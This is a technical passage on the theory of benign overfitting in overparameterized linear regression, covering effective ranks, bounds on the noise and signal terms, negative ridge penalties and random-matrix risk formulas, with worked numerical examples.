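### The lower bound, and what the proof needs

The lower bound uses the same fraction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ is at least (zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)²/‖zᵢ‖². It follows that, for any k up to n/c, direction i contributes at least

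(1/(cn)) · (1 + (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ + nλ_{k+1})/(nλᵢ))⁻²

with high probability, and this holds whether or not r_k is large. There may be infinitely many directions, and their contributions depend on one another. Bartlett and colleagues therefore prove a lemma that needs no independence. If each of several nonnegative quantities exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

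Suppose that r_k < bn for some k. The tail's total variance is then below bnλ_{k+1}, so the large bracket is at most b + 2 for each of the first k + 1 directions. Each of these directions contributes at least a constant over n, so the noise term is at least a constant times σ²(k + 1)/n. If r_k stays below bn for every k up to n/c, the noise term is at least a constant times σ², which is the first case of the theorem. When k* is smaller, the contributions again sum to k*/n + n/R_{k*}, up to constants.

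Independence of the coordinates is a strong assumption. Bartlett and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that it excludes infinite-dimensional models built from continuous kernels on finite-dimensional inputs. The features in such a model are all functions of the same few measurements, so they cannot vary independently.

Tsigler and Bartlett later proved the upper bound on the noise term without assuming independent coordinates. They require subgaussian inputs and a tail Gram matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at most L times its smallest, and their bound grows by a factor of L². It covers polynomial kernels on bounded data, for example. Their matching lower bound still assumes independent coordinates.

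### Why many weak directions are necessary

The lower bound on the noise term doesn't involve θ*, so it holds for every signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R_{k*} is at most the number of directions in the tail, p − k*. The expected excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is therefore at least σ²n/(cp), and it can tend to zero only if p grows faster than n. With p = 2n, twice the number of parameters needed for an exact fit, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/(2c) at every n. Muthukumar and colleagues derive a similar lower bound for every linear interpolator.

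A large p does not by itself make the noise term small. If λᵢ = 1/i², then r_k is close to k, so k* is about bn even when p is infinite. The variances fall so steeply that no tail starting well before bn has enough total variance compared with its largest member, and the noise term stays at or above a constant fraction of σ².

The more directions the tail has, the less equal their variances need to be. If the tail has ten times as many directions as there are data points, n/R_{k*} is near 0.1 only when the variances are nearly equal. If it has a thousand times as many directions as data points, n/R_{k*} is still near 0.1 when the effective rank is only 1% of the number of directions.

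### A gradual spectrum in numbers

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues use the spectrum λᵢ = 1/i, with p = 20,000 and n = 200, to show which eigenvalues most affect the noise term. It has no boundary between strong and weak directions. The total variance beyond k is the sum of 1/i from i = k + 1 to 20,000, and r_k is that sum multiplied by k + 1.

With b = 1, r₂₉ is about 195.6 and r₃₀ about 201.1, so k* = 30. The tail beyond it has a total variance of 6.49 and a sum of squares of 0.0327, which gives R₃₀ ≈ 1,285. The estimate of the noise term is

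σ²(30/200 + 200/1,285) ≈ σ²(0.150 + 0.156) ≈ 0.31σ².

The tail has 19,970 directions, but its effective rank is only about 6% of that. Directions 31 to 61 account for half of the error the tail adds by fitting noise. The remaining 19,939 directions supply 89% of the tail's total variance. They help mainly by increasing S, which reduces the noise that goes into the stronger tail directions.

The next table shows how the estimate changes with p and b when n stays at 200.

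| p | b | k* | k*/n | n/R_{k*} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 78 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Increasing p a hundredfold, from 20,000 to 2,000,000, reduces the estimate by less than half, because the added directions have so little variance that the tail's total variance grows only logarithmically with p.

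None of these numbers is a guaranteed bound, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants b, c and c₁, which can be as large as the proof requires. If c were 10, the noise part of the theorem would place the noise term between 0.03σ² and 3.1σ², ignoring the factor ln(1/δ). If c₁ were above 7, k* = 30 would fall under the first case. The theorem reliably shows how the noise term changes along a sequence of problems, but for a single data set it gives only an order of magnitude. For this spectrum, exact formulas give a noise term of about 0.18σ², so the estimate with b = 1 is too high by a factor of 1.7.

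Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, obtain explicit constants by assuming that the inputs behave like Gaussian ones. They start from a closed-form estimate of the expected loss and treat it as exact. For pure noise, they show that the interpolator's expected loss divided by σ² is at most

(1 − k/n)⁻² (1 − n/R_k)⁻¹

for every k < n with R_k > n. One can then choose the k that gives the smallest value. In the example this is k = 18, where the product is 1.55, so the noise term is at most 0.55σ². Their lower bound, which also has explicit constants, gives 0.034σ². These limits are still a factor of 16 apart, but they contain no unknown constants.

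### Fixed covariance in infinite dimensions

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero, after rescaling so that λ₁ = 1. The condition on r₀ keeps the error in recovering the signal small. It also limits the total variance, which works against the other two conditions because they favour a heavy tail of eigenvalues.

With one fixed covariance and infinitely many directions, very few spectra are benign. Among those of the form λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are. For these, r_k grows like k ln k, which is just fast enough for k*/n to vanish. If α is above 1, r_k grows only in proportion to k, apart from small corrections. It then reaches bn when k is a fixed fraction or multiple of n, so k*/n does not vanish. If α is below 1, or if α = 1 and β is at most 1, the variances have an infinite sum,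 so the inputs have infinite average squared length.

Variances that decay exponentially do even worse than those that decay as a power of k. If λ_k = e^(−k), every r_k is about 1.58, so no boundary qualifies once n is 2 or more.

In general, the window is narrow because r_k can grow neither too slowly nor too quickly. Benign overfitting needs r_k to grow faster than k, at least when r_k increases steadily. But the total variance of the tail must also shrink to zero as k grows, and removing direction k + 1 lowers that total by the fraction 1/r_k. In infinite dimensions no single removal takes everything that is left, so the total can shrink to zero only if the sum of all the 1/r_k is infinite. Growth like k ln k satisfies both requirements, but growth like k^1.01 makes the sum finite. Bartlett remarks in the lecture that the sum of the variances "must almost diverge".

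Even for the spectra that qualify, the bound shrinks very slowly. For α = 1 and β = 2, with b = 1, k* solves k ln k ≈ n, and both k*/n and n/R_{k*} are roughly 1/ln k*. Their sum falls to 0.1 only when k* is about 500 million and n is about ten billion. The result shows that a fixed spectrum can be benign, but it can hardly explain good predictions from a data set of ordinary size.

More spectra allow benign overfitting if the spectrum may change with n. Take λ_k = k^(−(1+aₙ)), still with infinitely many directions. The noise term is then of order aₙσ², and the total variance is about 1/aₙ. Overfitting is benign exactly when aₙ tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. For example, with aₙ = 1/√n, the noise term falls like 1/√n, much faster than the logarithmic rate for a fixed spectrum.

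### Why finite dimension makes it less special

In finite dimension the variances don't have to taper off, because the tail can stay flat for as long as necessary and then stop. With p equal variances, r_k is p − k, which is far above n for every small k if p is far above n. Any finite list of variances has a finite sum, so the variances can decay more slowly than those of an infinite-dimensional covariance could. The only limit is that their sum must stay well below n.

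Bartlett and colleagues show this by adding a small isotropic part to a spectrum that would not be benign without it. Independent measurement errors of equal variance in all the inputs add such a part. Let λ_k = γ_k + εₙ for k up to pₙ, where γ_k decays like e^(−k/τ) for a fixed τ. The sequence is benign exactly when pₙ grows faster than n and the total variance of the isotropic part, εₙpₙ, is far below n but not exponentially small compared with n.

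The boundary in this case is at about τ ln(n/(εₙpₙ)), where the exponential part has fallen to S/n. If εₙpₙ were exponentially small, the exponential part would take a number of steps proportional to n to fall that far, and k*/n would not vanish. Past the boundary the tail is nearly flat, and R_{k*} is of order min(pₙ, n²).

For example, take γ_k = e^(−k), n = 1,000, p = 100,000 and ε = 0.001. With b = 1, the boundary is at k* = 2 and R₂ is about 97,000, so the estimated noise term is 0.012σ². The isotropic part adds only 0.001 to each variance, but without it k* would be infinite and the noise term would be at least a constant times σ².

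A slowly decaying spectrum can also be benign if it is truncated. If λ_k = k^(−α) for k up to pₙ, with α strictly between 0 and 1, the sequence is benign exactly when pₙ grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)). For α = 1/2, pₙ must grow faster than n but more slowly than n². The upper limit makes the total variance grow more slowly than n. With n = 200, p = 20,000 and α = 1/2, the estimated noise term is 0.026σ², less than a tenth of the value for λᵢ = 1/i. But the total variance is about 281, which exceeds n, so the interpolator loses much of the signal.

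The paper's condition for a benign spectrum is too strict at α = 1. An appendix to the preprint requires ln pₙ to grow faster than √n, and Bartlett's lecture repeats this. The derivation omits a factor of k from R_k, which should be about k ln²(p/k). In the example with λᵢ = 1/i, the corrected expression gives about 1,270 at k = 30, close to the true value of 1,285. Without the factor, it gives 42. With the factor restored, both k*/n and n/R_{k*} are of order 1/ln(pₙ/n), so the spectrum is benign whenever pₙ grows faster than n and ln pₙ grows more slowly than n.

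Finite dimension therefore allows a broad range of spectra instead of one exact rate of decay, but p must keep growing faster than n. For a single data set, the criterion is whether k*/n + n/R_{k*} is small at its n.

Checking that requires accurate estimates of the small eigenvalues. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues construct pairs of covariance sequences whose difference becomes negligible relative to their size, as measured by two standard matrix norms. Their approximation to the noise term tends to zero for one sequence and to about 0.17σ² for the other. This is possible because a few large variances can dominate those norms, while the effective ranks depend on ratios within the tail. Proportional errors have much less effect. If every eigenvalue estimate is within a factor of 1.1 of the true value, v changes by a factor of at most 1.1⁴, or about 1.46.

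## Finite-sample bounds on how much of the signal is learned

The excess risk contains a signal term, θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*, as well as a noise term, so a model with a small noise term can still predict poorly. For example, the rule that always predicts zero has no noise term. The signal term depends on both the spectrum and where θ* lies relative to the principal directions.

Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the difference with 60 noisy observations of the curve cos(3x), which they interpolate using 2,000 cosine waves. If all the waves have the same weight, the fitted curve passes through every observation and is close to zero everywhere else. If they divide the m-th wave by m, the curve still passes through every observation but follows cos(3x) between them. The noise still adds some error to the second fit, because the variances of the scaled waves fall like 1/m², which is too fast for benign overfitting.

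### The first bound and why it is loose

Recall that the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the signal term by a constant times

‖θ*‖²λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)}.

A bound of this form follows from a short argument. Since Π projects onto the directions that the training inputs do not reach, XΠ = 0. Subtracting XᵀX/n from Σ therefore leaves the signal term unchanged:

θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ* = θ*ᵀΠ(Σ − XᵀX/n)Πθ* ≤ ‖θ*‖² ‖Σ − XᵀX/n‖.

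The last factor is how far the sample covariance is from Σ in the direction where they differ most. For subgaussian inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, this factor is at most a constant times λ₁ times the maximum above.

This argument uses the length of θ* but not its direction, so the bound is the same whether the signal lies in the strongest direction or a weak one. In the worked example with ten strong directions, n = 1,000 and a total weak variance of 100, r₀ is 110. The bound is at least 0.33 even if its constant is 1, whereas the actual signal term is 0.008.

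For some signals, though, a large r₀ is harmful. Bartlett and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs and noise variance ‖θ*‖²λ₁. They show that for every Σ and every length, there is a θ* of that length for which the interpolator's excess risk is at least a constant fraction of ‖θ*‖²λ₁ with probability at least 1/4, if r₀ exceeds a constant times n ln(1 + r₀). A guarantee for every θ* of a given length therefore needs r₀ to be small compared with n, apart from the logarithm. A better bound has to take the direction of θ* into account.

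### A ridge part and a noise-absorbing part

*A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property of the minimum ℓ₂-norm interpolant estimator* (Lecué and Shang, 2022) starts from an exact description of θ̂. For any k, let X_H be the part of the training inputs in the first k directions and X_T the part in the remaining directions. As before, A_k = X_T X_Tᵀ is the tail's contribution to the Gram matrix.

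Suppose the head weights are β. The tail then has to fit the residual y − X_Hβ, and the shortest tail weights that do so are X_TᵀA_k⁻¹(y − X_Hβ). Adding their squared length to that of β gives the total squared length of the interpolator. The head part of θ̂ is therefore the β that minimizes

(y − X_Hβ)ᵀA_k⁻¹(y − X_Hβ) + ‖β‖².

If all eigenvalues of A_k are close to the tail's total variance S, multiplying this expression by S gives approximately ‖y − X_Hβ‖² + S‖β‖², which is the objective for ridge regression on the head with penalty S. The earlier calculation gave the same result for a spectrum with two levels, but this argument applies to any spectrum whose tail keeps the eigenvalues of A_k close to S.

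Lecué and Shang use the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, a result about random slices of high-dimensional shapes, to explain what makes a tail suitable. The tail variances define an ellipsoid that may be far from round, but a random n-dimensional slice through it is nearly round if n is at most a small constant times the Dvoretzky dimension. For an ellipsoid, this dimension lies between r_k/4 and r_k, so the effective rank r_k measures how large a slice can be and still be nearly round. When the slice is nearly round, fitting residuals of equal overall size takes tail weights of roughly equal length, however the residuals are spread across the training points.

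The tail weights fit the tail's signal in the same way as they fit the noise. Even if the head weights were exactly right, the residual would be X_Tθ*_T + ε, where θ*_T is the part of θ* in the tail, and the interpolator cannot separate the two terms. Lecué and Shang therefore treat the sum as noise and describe the tail part of θ̂ as "not expected to be a good estimator of anything".

### The sharper bound, term by term

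Tsigler and Bartlett turned this picture into a bound. Let θᵢ* = vᵢᵀθ* be the true coefficient along direction i, and let S be the total variance beyond k*. If k* is a small enough fraction of n and the eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix are within a constant factor of each other, then with high probability

signal term ≤ c [ Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ*² + (S/n)² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ*²/λᵢ ].

With an explicit ridge penalty τ, the same bound holds with S + τ in place of S, including in the definition of k*.

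The first sum is the variance that the tail signal contributes to the labels. All of it counts as error, as if the learned tail weights were zero. The second sum is the error of ridge regression in the head. In a direction with variance λᵢ, a penalty of S multiplies the true coefficient by about nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + S), so the missing fraction is at most S/(nλᵢ). Squaring this fraction and multiplying by the signal's variance λᵢθᵢ*² gives (S/n)²θᵢ*²/λᵢ.

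The sharp boundary at k* is only a convenience. Tsigler and Bartlett also write the bound as a single sum,

Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ*² [(S/n)/(λᵢ + S/n)]²,

which differs from the two-part expression by at most a factor of 4 when b = 1. It is the excess risk that ridge regression would have if it knew Σ exactly and its penalty, spread over the n examples, were S/n each. The next table applies it to the gradual spectrum λᵢ = 1/i with n = 200 and p = 20,000, where k* = 30 and S/n is about 0.032.

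| Direction i | Variance | Share of the coefficient kept | Share of the signal's variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 76% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.033 | 51% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 24% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3% | 94% |

The interpolator therefore learns directions gradually less well as their variance falls, with no abrupt change between directions 30 and 31. The share of the signal's variance that becomes error is smaller than the missing share of the coefficient because the loss is squared. For example, if half the coefficient is missing, a quarter of the variance becomes error.

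For a signal in the strongest direction, the new bound improves greatly on the first, replacing the factor √(r₀/n) with one of at most (r₀/n)². For a θ* of fixed length, the least favourable direction has variance S/n. Much weaker directions barely affect the labels, and the interpolator learns much stronger ones well. In the least favourable direction, the single sum is ‖θ*‖²S/(4n), which is at most ‖θ*‖²λ₁r₀/(4n). The new bound is therefore proportional to r₀/n even in the worst case, instead of √(r₀/n).

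It is harder to establish whether the bound is tight for every θ*, because the signal term contains products θᵢ*θⱼ* of different coefficients, which could cancel part of the error. Tsigler and Bartlett give each coefficient a random sign so that these products average to zero. They prove that the average signal term is then at least a constant fraction of the upper bound, provided that reordering the rescaled coordinates does not change their joint distribution. This result does not rule out a much smaller signal term for a particular θ*.

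For Gaussian inputs, Lecué and Shang rule this out up to a constant factor. Their lower bound on the expected excess risk holds for every θ* and matches the upper bound, if k* is at most a constant times n and nλ₁ is at least a constant times S. Random signs are unnecessary because reversing the sign of one Gaussian coordinate leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so the terms containing products of different coefficients already average to zero over training sets.

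### What replaces independent coordinates

Tsigler and Bartlett avoid the assumption of independent coordinates by separating the whole head at once instead of one direction at a time. Setting the derivative of Lecué and Shang's minimization problem to zero gives

θ̂_H = X_HᵀA_k⁻¹(y − X_Hθ̂_H),

and this identity, in an equivalent form, is the starting point of their proof. Two facts about the data are then enough for the main steps. The first is that X_HᵀX_H is close to nΣ_H, where Σ_H is the covariance of the head, as it is in ordinary regression with k far below n. The other is that the largest eigenvalue of A_k is at most L times the smallest. In Tsigler and Bartlett's first preprint, the bound on the signal term grows like L⁴, so it is informative only if L is moderate.

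A high effective rank does not guarantee a moderate L when the coordinates depend on each other. The diagonal entries of A_k are the squared lengths of the training inputs' tails, and they all lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of A_k, so one input with a very short tail is enough to make L large. Tsigler and Bartlett show this by taking inputs from any subgaussian distribution and multiplying each one by either √2 or 0, with equal probability. The covariance is unchanged and the inputs are still subgaussian, but with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ some training input is zero, and no linear rule can fit its noisy label.

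For subgaussian inputs, they prove that L is moderate if r_k is at least L²n and no training input has a tail much shorter than average. Slightly weaker versions of both conditions are also necessary. They also control L for heavy-tailed inputs, using slightly more than four moments, if the tails vary little in length. Lecué and Shang go further with heavy-tailed data but still assume independent coordinates. They obtain the same rate as in the Gaussian case when the coordinates are also symmetric, with moments controlled only up to an order of about ln n, and the noise has slightly more than four moments.

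### The combined conditions and alignment

Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, restate the results for the Euclidean norm as one necessary and sufficient condition. For a fixed noise variance, it is equivalent to all four of these quantities tending to zero:

| Quantity | Source of error |
|---|---|
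| k*/n | noise in the head |
| n/R_{k*} | noise in the tail |
| Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ*² | signal in the tail |
| (S/n) Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ*² | shrinkage of the signal in the head |

The shrinkage condition is equivalent to requiring the head term in Tsigler and Bartlett's bound, (S/n)²Σθᵢ*²/λᵢ, to tend to zero, as long as the variance that the head signal contributes to the labels, Σ_{i≤k*} λᵢθᵢ*², stays bounded. Every head variance exceeds S/(bn), so their term is at most b times the expression in the table. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expression in the table is at most the square root of the product of their term and the head signal's contribution to the label variance. If that contribution grows without limit, the expression in the table can diverge even though the signal term tends to zero, so the condition is then sufficient but not necessary.

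In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification*, Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) find the same conditions for a linear classifier trained on data with some wrong labels, when the centres of the two classes are very far apart.

Adamczak and colleagues call the requirement on θ* an alignment property. A signal is aligned with the covariance if nearly all the variance it contributes to the labels comes from directions with variance well above S/n. In the worked example, the interpolator loses less than 1% of the signal's variance if the signal lies in a strong direction and almost all of it if the signal lies in a weak direction, although the spectrum and the noise term are the same in both cases.

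The second signal has a coefficient of about 32 because the variance in the weak direction is only 0.001. A coefficient of 1 would add only 0.001 to the variance of the labels, so losing that signal would hardly matter. If ‖θ*‖ stays bounded and S/n tends to zero, both signal conditions hold for any direction of θ*. With λ₁ = 1, r₀/n is at most k*/n + S/n, so these are the same spectra that Bartlett and colleagues call benign. The sharper conditions also cover cases where ‖θ*‖ grows with n, and in those cases the outcome depends on the direction of θ*.

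The signal affects the error but not where the head should end. Lecué and Shang's upper bound holds for splits other than the one at k*, including some with more than n directions in the head. Their lower bound shows that no other split improves on the one at k* by more than a constant factor, even when the signal extends far into the tail.

### When the tail already penalizes too much

Ridge regression with penalty τ acts on the head with a total penalty of about S + τ. If S alone is larger than the best penalty for the head, a positive τ makes predictions worse and a negative one can improve them. The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y still makes sense for negative τ, as long as −τ is below the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, but the result no longer interpolates the data. Its training residuals are τ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y, so a negative τ makes the predictions overshoot the labels.

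Raising τ always lowers the noise term, so only the signal term can favour a negative penalty. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) shows that when p/n is roughly constant and there is no label noise, the best τ is negative if the signal is stronger in high-variance directions. If the signal is stronger in low-variance directions, a positive τ helps even without noise. In the isotropic case without noise, the best τ is zero. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result on negative penalties to signals that follow the order of the variances less strictly.

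Tsigler and Bartlett give sufficient conditions for finite n, assuming independent coordinates and random signs for the coefficients of θ*. Let B_H = (S/n)²Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ*²/λᵢ be the shrinkage error in the head when τ = 0. Rearranged, their conditions are that

- σ²k*/n and σ²n/R_{k*} are both at most a small constant times B_H,
- Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ*² is also at most a small constant times B_H, and
- r_{k*} is at least a large constant times n.

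The τ with the smallest expected excess risk is then negative with probability at least 1 − ce^(−n/c). So a negative penalty is best when shrinkage in the head is by far the largest source of error and the effective rank jumps from below bn to far above n at the boundary. Tsigler and Bartlett do not show that these conditions are necessary. They describe an earlier theorem by Kobak and colleagues as the special case of one strong direction. Kobak and colleagues also studied real data.

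The jump in effective rank matters because it limits how much of the built-in penalty a negative τ can cancel. The eigenvalues of A_k spread around S, and τ cannot safely go below the negative of the smallest one. With N equal weak variances s² and N far above n, the spread is of order s²√(nN), while S = Ns². The remaining penalty S + τ can therefore be smaller than S by a factor of order √(N/n), but reducing it increases the noise in the tail.

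The worked example shows both outcomes. With s² = 0.001, the shrinkage error is about 0.01 and the noise term about 0.02, so the conditions fail. The best τ is about +10, and it lowers the excess risk by only about 1%, because the tail's own penalty of 100 is already close to ideal. With s² = 0.01, S equals n and shrinkage is much the larger error. Large-sample formulas then give these values, with σ² = ‖θ*‖² = 1:

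| Added penalty τ | Signal term | Noise term | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| 0 (interpolator) | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.26 |
| −550 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| −750 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The best penalty is near −550. At −750, τ nearly cancels the smallest eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix (about 810), and the noise term rises steeply.

At τ = −550 the training error is about 1.9, almost as high as the 2.0 from always predicting zero. The interpolator has zero training error, yet its excess risk is higher. Multiplying the interpolator by 1.9, the earlier correction, gives a still lower excess risk of 0.06. Rescaling enlarges every part of the fit by the same factor, whereas a negative penalty most enlarges the parts along the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues, and those parts contain mainly noise.

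## Exact risk formulas from random matrix theory

The finite-sample bounds do not specify their constants. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, supplies them. When n and p are both large, the excess risk usually varies little between training sets, and a formula in n, σ², θ* and the covariance spectrum approximates it. The more precise figures in the worked example and the figures for negative penalties came from such formulas.

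### A fixed ratio of parameters to data points

Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together while p/n approaches a constant γ. Suppose the inputs are isotropic with variance 1 and θ* has a fixed length. If γ is below 1, the excess risk of least squares tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to

‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The signal term is the same as in the earlier estimate for p far above n, but the noise term is larger when p is close to n. For Gaussian inputs, the expected noise term is σ²n/(p − n − 1), which is the classical formula σ²p/(n − p − 1) with n and p swapped.

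The next table uses σ² = 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 5, so always predicting zero has an excess risk of 5. The last column is for ridge regression with the best penalty.

| p/n | Signal term | Noise term | Excess risk | Excess risk of tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
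| 100 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.96 | 4.96 |

The excess risk grows without bound as γ approaches 1 from either side, and falls again beyond it. This second fall is the double descent that Belkin and colleagues described. The peak comes entirely from noise, which the near-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ amplify when p is close to n. For γ > 1, the squared length of θ̂ tends to ‖θ*‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which decreases as γ grows because more inputs contribute to fitting the noise. Tuned ridge regression has no peak, so double descent results from using too small a penalty near p = n.

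In this model the interpolator never matches the best linear predictor, because the signal term is small only when γ is close to 1, where the noise term is large. If ‖θ*‖ is larger than σ, the lowest excess risk for any γ above 1 is 2σ‖θ*‖ − σ², which is more than σ². If ‖θ*‖ is σ or less, the interpolator always does worse than predicting zero.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to large models, because the signal keeps the same strength as p grows and the added inputs bring no new information. Hastie and colleagues therefore also study labels that depend on inputs the regression leaves out. The missing inputs act as extra noise, and a larger p leaves fewer out. Suppose the share of the signal left out falls like 1/(1 + γ), with σ² = 1 and a total squared signal length of 5. Every γ between 0 and 1 then gives a worse result than predicting zero. The best model has between five and six times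 as many parameters as data points, but its excess risk, measured against a rule that sees all the inputs, is about 4.6, barely below the 5 from predicting zero.

### Inputs that share a few hidden variables

Adding inputs helps far more when they all carry information about the same few quantities. The latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues extends the earlier sensor example from one quantity to d. The label is a linear function of d hidden variables plus noise. Each input is the sum of a different combination of the hidden variables and an independent error, both with variance 1. If the combinations cover the hidden variables evenly, Σ has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/d and p − d eigenvalues equal to 1, and θ* lies entirely in the span of the d eigenvectors with the larger eigenvalue.

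The values below use d = 20, n = 400, hidden coefficients of total length 1, and label noise of variance 1.

| p/n | Expected loss of the best linear predictor | Excess risk of the interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.04 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.005 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.0005 | 0.06 |

The interpolator's excess risk keeps falling as p grows and approaches 0.050. Least squares on the 20 hidden variables, if they could be observed, would have an excess risk of 0.053, slightly above the interpolator's limit. For the interpolator's excess risk to vanish, d/n must also tend to zero.

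Adding a positive ridge penalty can be useless here. With the strong variances rescaled to 1, the variances of the weak directions sum to about d, however many inputs there are, so the interpolator has a built-in penalty of about d. The best penalty for ridge regression on the hidden variables themselves is d times the noise variance divided by the squared length of the hidden coefficients. Hastie and colleagues plot a case with n/d = 20 and a noise variance of 0.01, where the built-in penalty is about a hundred times that value, and find that the best additional penalty tends to zero at large p/n even though the labels are noisy. With isotropic inputs, however, the best penalty on average over the direction of θ* is τ = pσ²/‖θ*‖². It is always positive when there is noise, and ridge regression with that penalty beats the interpolator at every γ.

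### The formula for any spectrum

For a general spectrum with more than n positive eigenvalues, let κ be the positive number that solves

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n, and let v = (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)².

Then

noise term ≈ σ²v/(1 − v),

signal term ≈ (1/(1 − v)) Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ*² (κ/(λᵢ + κ))².

Hastie and colleagues state an equivalent result in different symbols. (The general noise formula in their preprint lacks a factor that their formula for the latent-space model includes.)

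The ratio λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the share of the true coefficient that the interpolator learns in direction i, on average over training sets. It learns half when the variance λᵢ equals κ, 90% when λᵢ = 9κ, and 10% when λᵢ = κ/9. So κ separates the directions the interpolator mostly learns from those it mostly doesn't. The shares add up to n whatever p is, because n data points determine n dimensions of the parameter vector.

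The equation for κ follows from Bartlett and colleagues' method of removing one direction at a time. In their notation, the interpolator keeps a share λᵢq/(1 + λᵢq) of the coefficient in direction i, where q = zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ. Because zᵢ is independent of A₋ᵢ, q is close to the trace of A₋ᵢ⁻¹, which is nearly the same for every i. If we call this common value 1/κ, the share becomes λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). The shares sum to the trace of the projection onto the span of the training inputs, which is exactly n. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses related leave-one-out arguments to derive the corresponding formulas for ridge regression.

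The factor 1/(1 − v) has a neat explanation in terms of a simpler problem, which Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, spell out. Suppose one could observe each coefficient separately, as √λᵢ θᵢ* plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n, and then applied ridge regression with penalty κ. The excess risk would be b + ω²v, where b is the sum in the signal term without its factor 1/(1 − v). In the original regression, errors in the other coefficients disturb the estimate of each one, much as label noise does. To account for them, ω² has to equal σ² plus the excess risk itself. Solving

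excess risk = b + (σ² + excess risk)v

gives (b + σ²v)/(1 − v), the sum of the two terms above.

Han and Xu (2026) prove in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* that the simpler problem describes more than the average squared error. When p/n stays near a constant above 1, any function of θ̂ that changes no faster than θ̂ is, with high probability, close to its average in the simpler problem. The interpolator therefore behaves like a ridge estimate with the positive penalty κ.

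For isotropic inputs, every share must equal n/p, so κ = γ − 1 and v = 1/γ. The two formulas then become σ²/(γ − 1) and ‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ), which match the earlier results.

### How κ and v relate to effective ranks

For the gradual spectrum λᵢ = 1/i with p = 20,000 and n = 200, the equation gives κ = 0.0323. The first 30 directions have variance above κ. Here v = 0.152, so the noise term is (0.152/0.848)σ² ≈ 0.18σ².

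The effective-rank expression k*/n + n/R_{k*} gave 0.31σ² because it counts the same directions more crudely. It counts each of the 30 head directions as 1, but the interpolator learns many of them only partly, and their squared shares add up to 14.9. The expression counts the tail as the equivalent of 31 directions, but the tail's squared shares add up to 15.6. Both counts are therefore about twice the sums of squared shares, and the factor 1/(1 − v) makes up only some of the difference.

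Laitinen Imanov and colleagues prove that the two measures always agree up to constants. If k directions have variance κ or more, and k is at most n/2, then

(1/4)(k/n + n/(4R_k)) ≤ v ≤ k/n + 4n/R_k.

This is because directions with variance λᵢ above κ have shares between 1/2 and 1, while those with variance below κ have shares between λᵢ/(2κ) and λᵢ/κ. The shares must also sum to n, which keeps κ within a factor of 2 of S/n, where S is the total variance beyond direction k. In the example, S/n is 0.0324, almost the same as κ. Tsigler and Bartlett's single sum for the signal term used S/n in place of κ and omitted the factor 1/(1 − v), so the losses it gave for this spectrum were about 15% too small.

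Laitinen Imanov and colleagues also checked the formula by simulation. With λᵢ = 1/i, n = 150 and about 3,000 inputs, the formula predicted an excess risk of 0.084, and the average over 100 simulated training sets was 0.086.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

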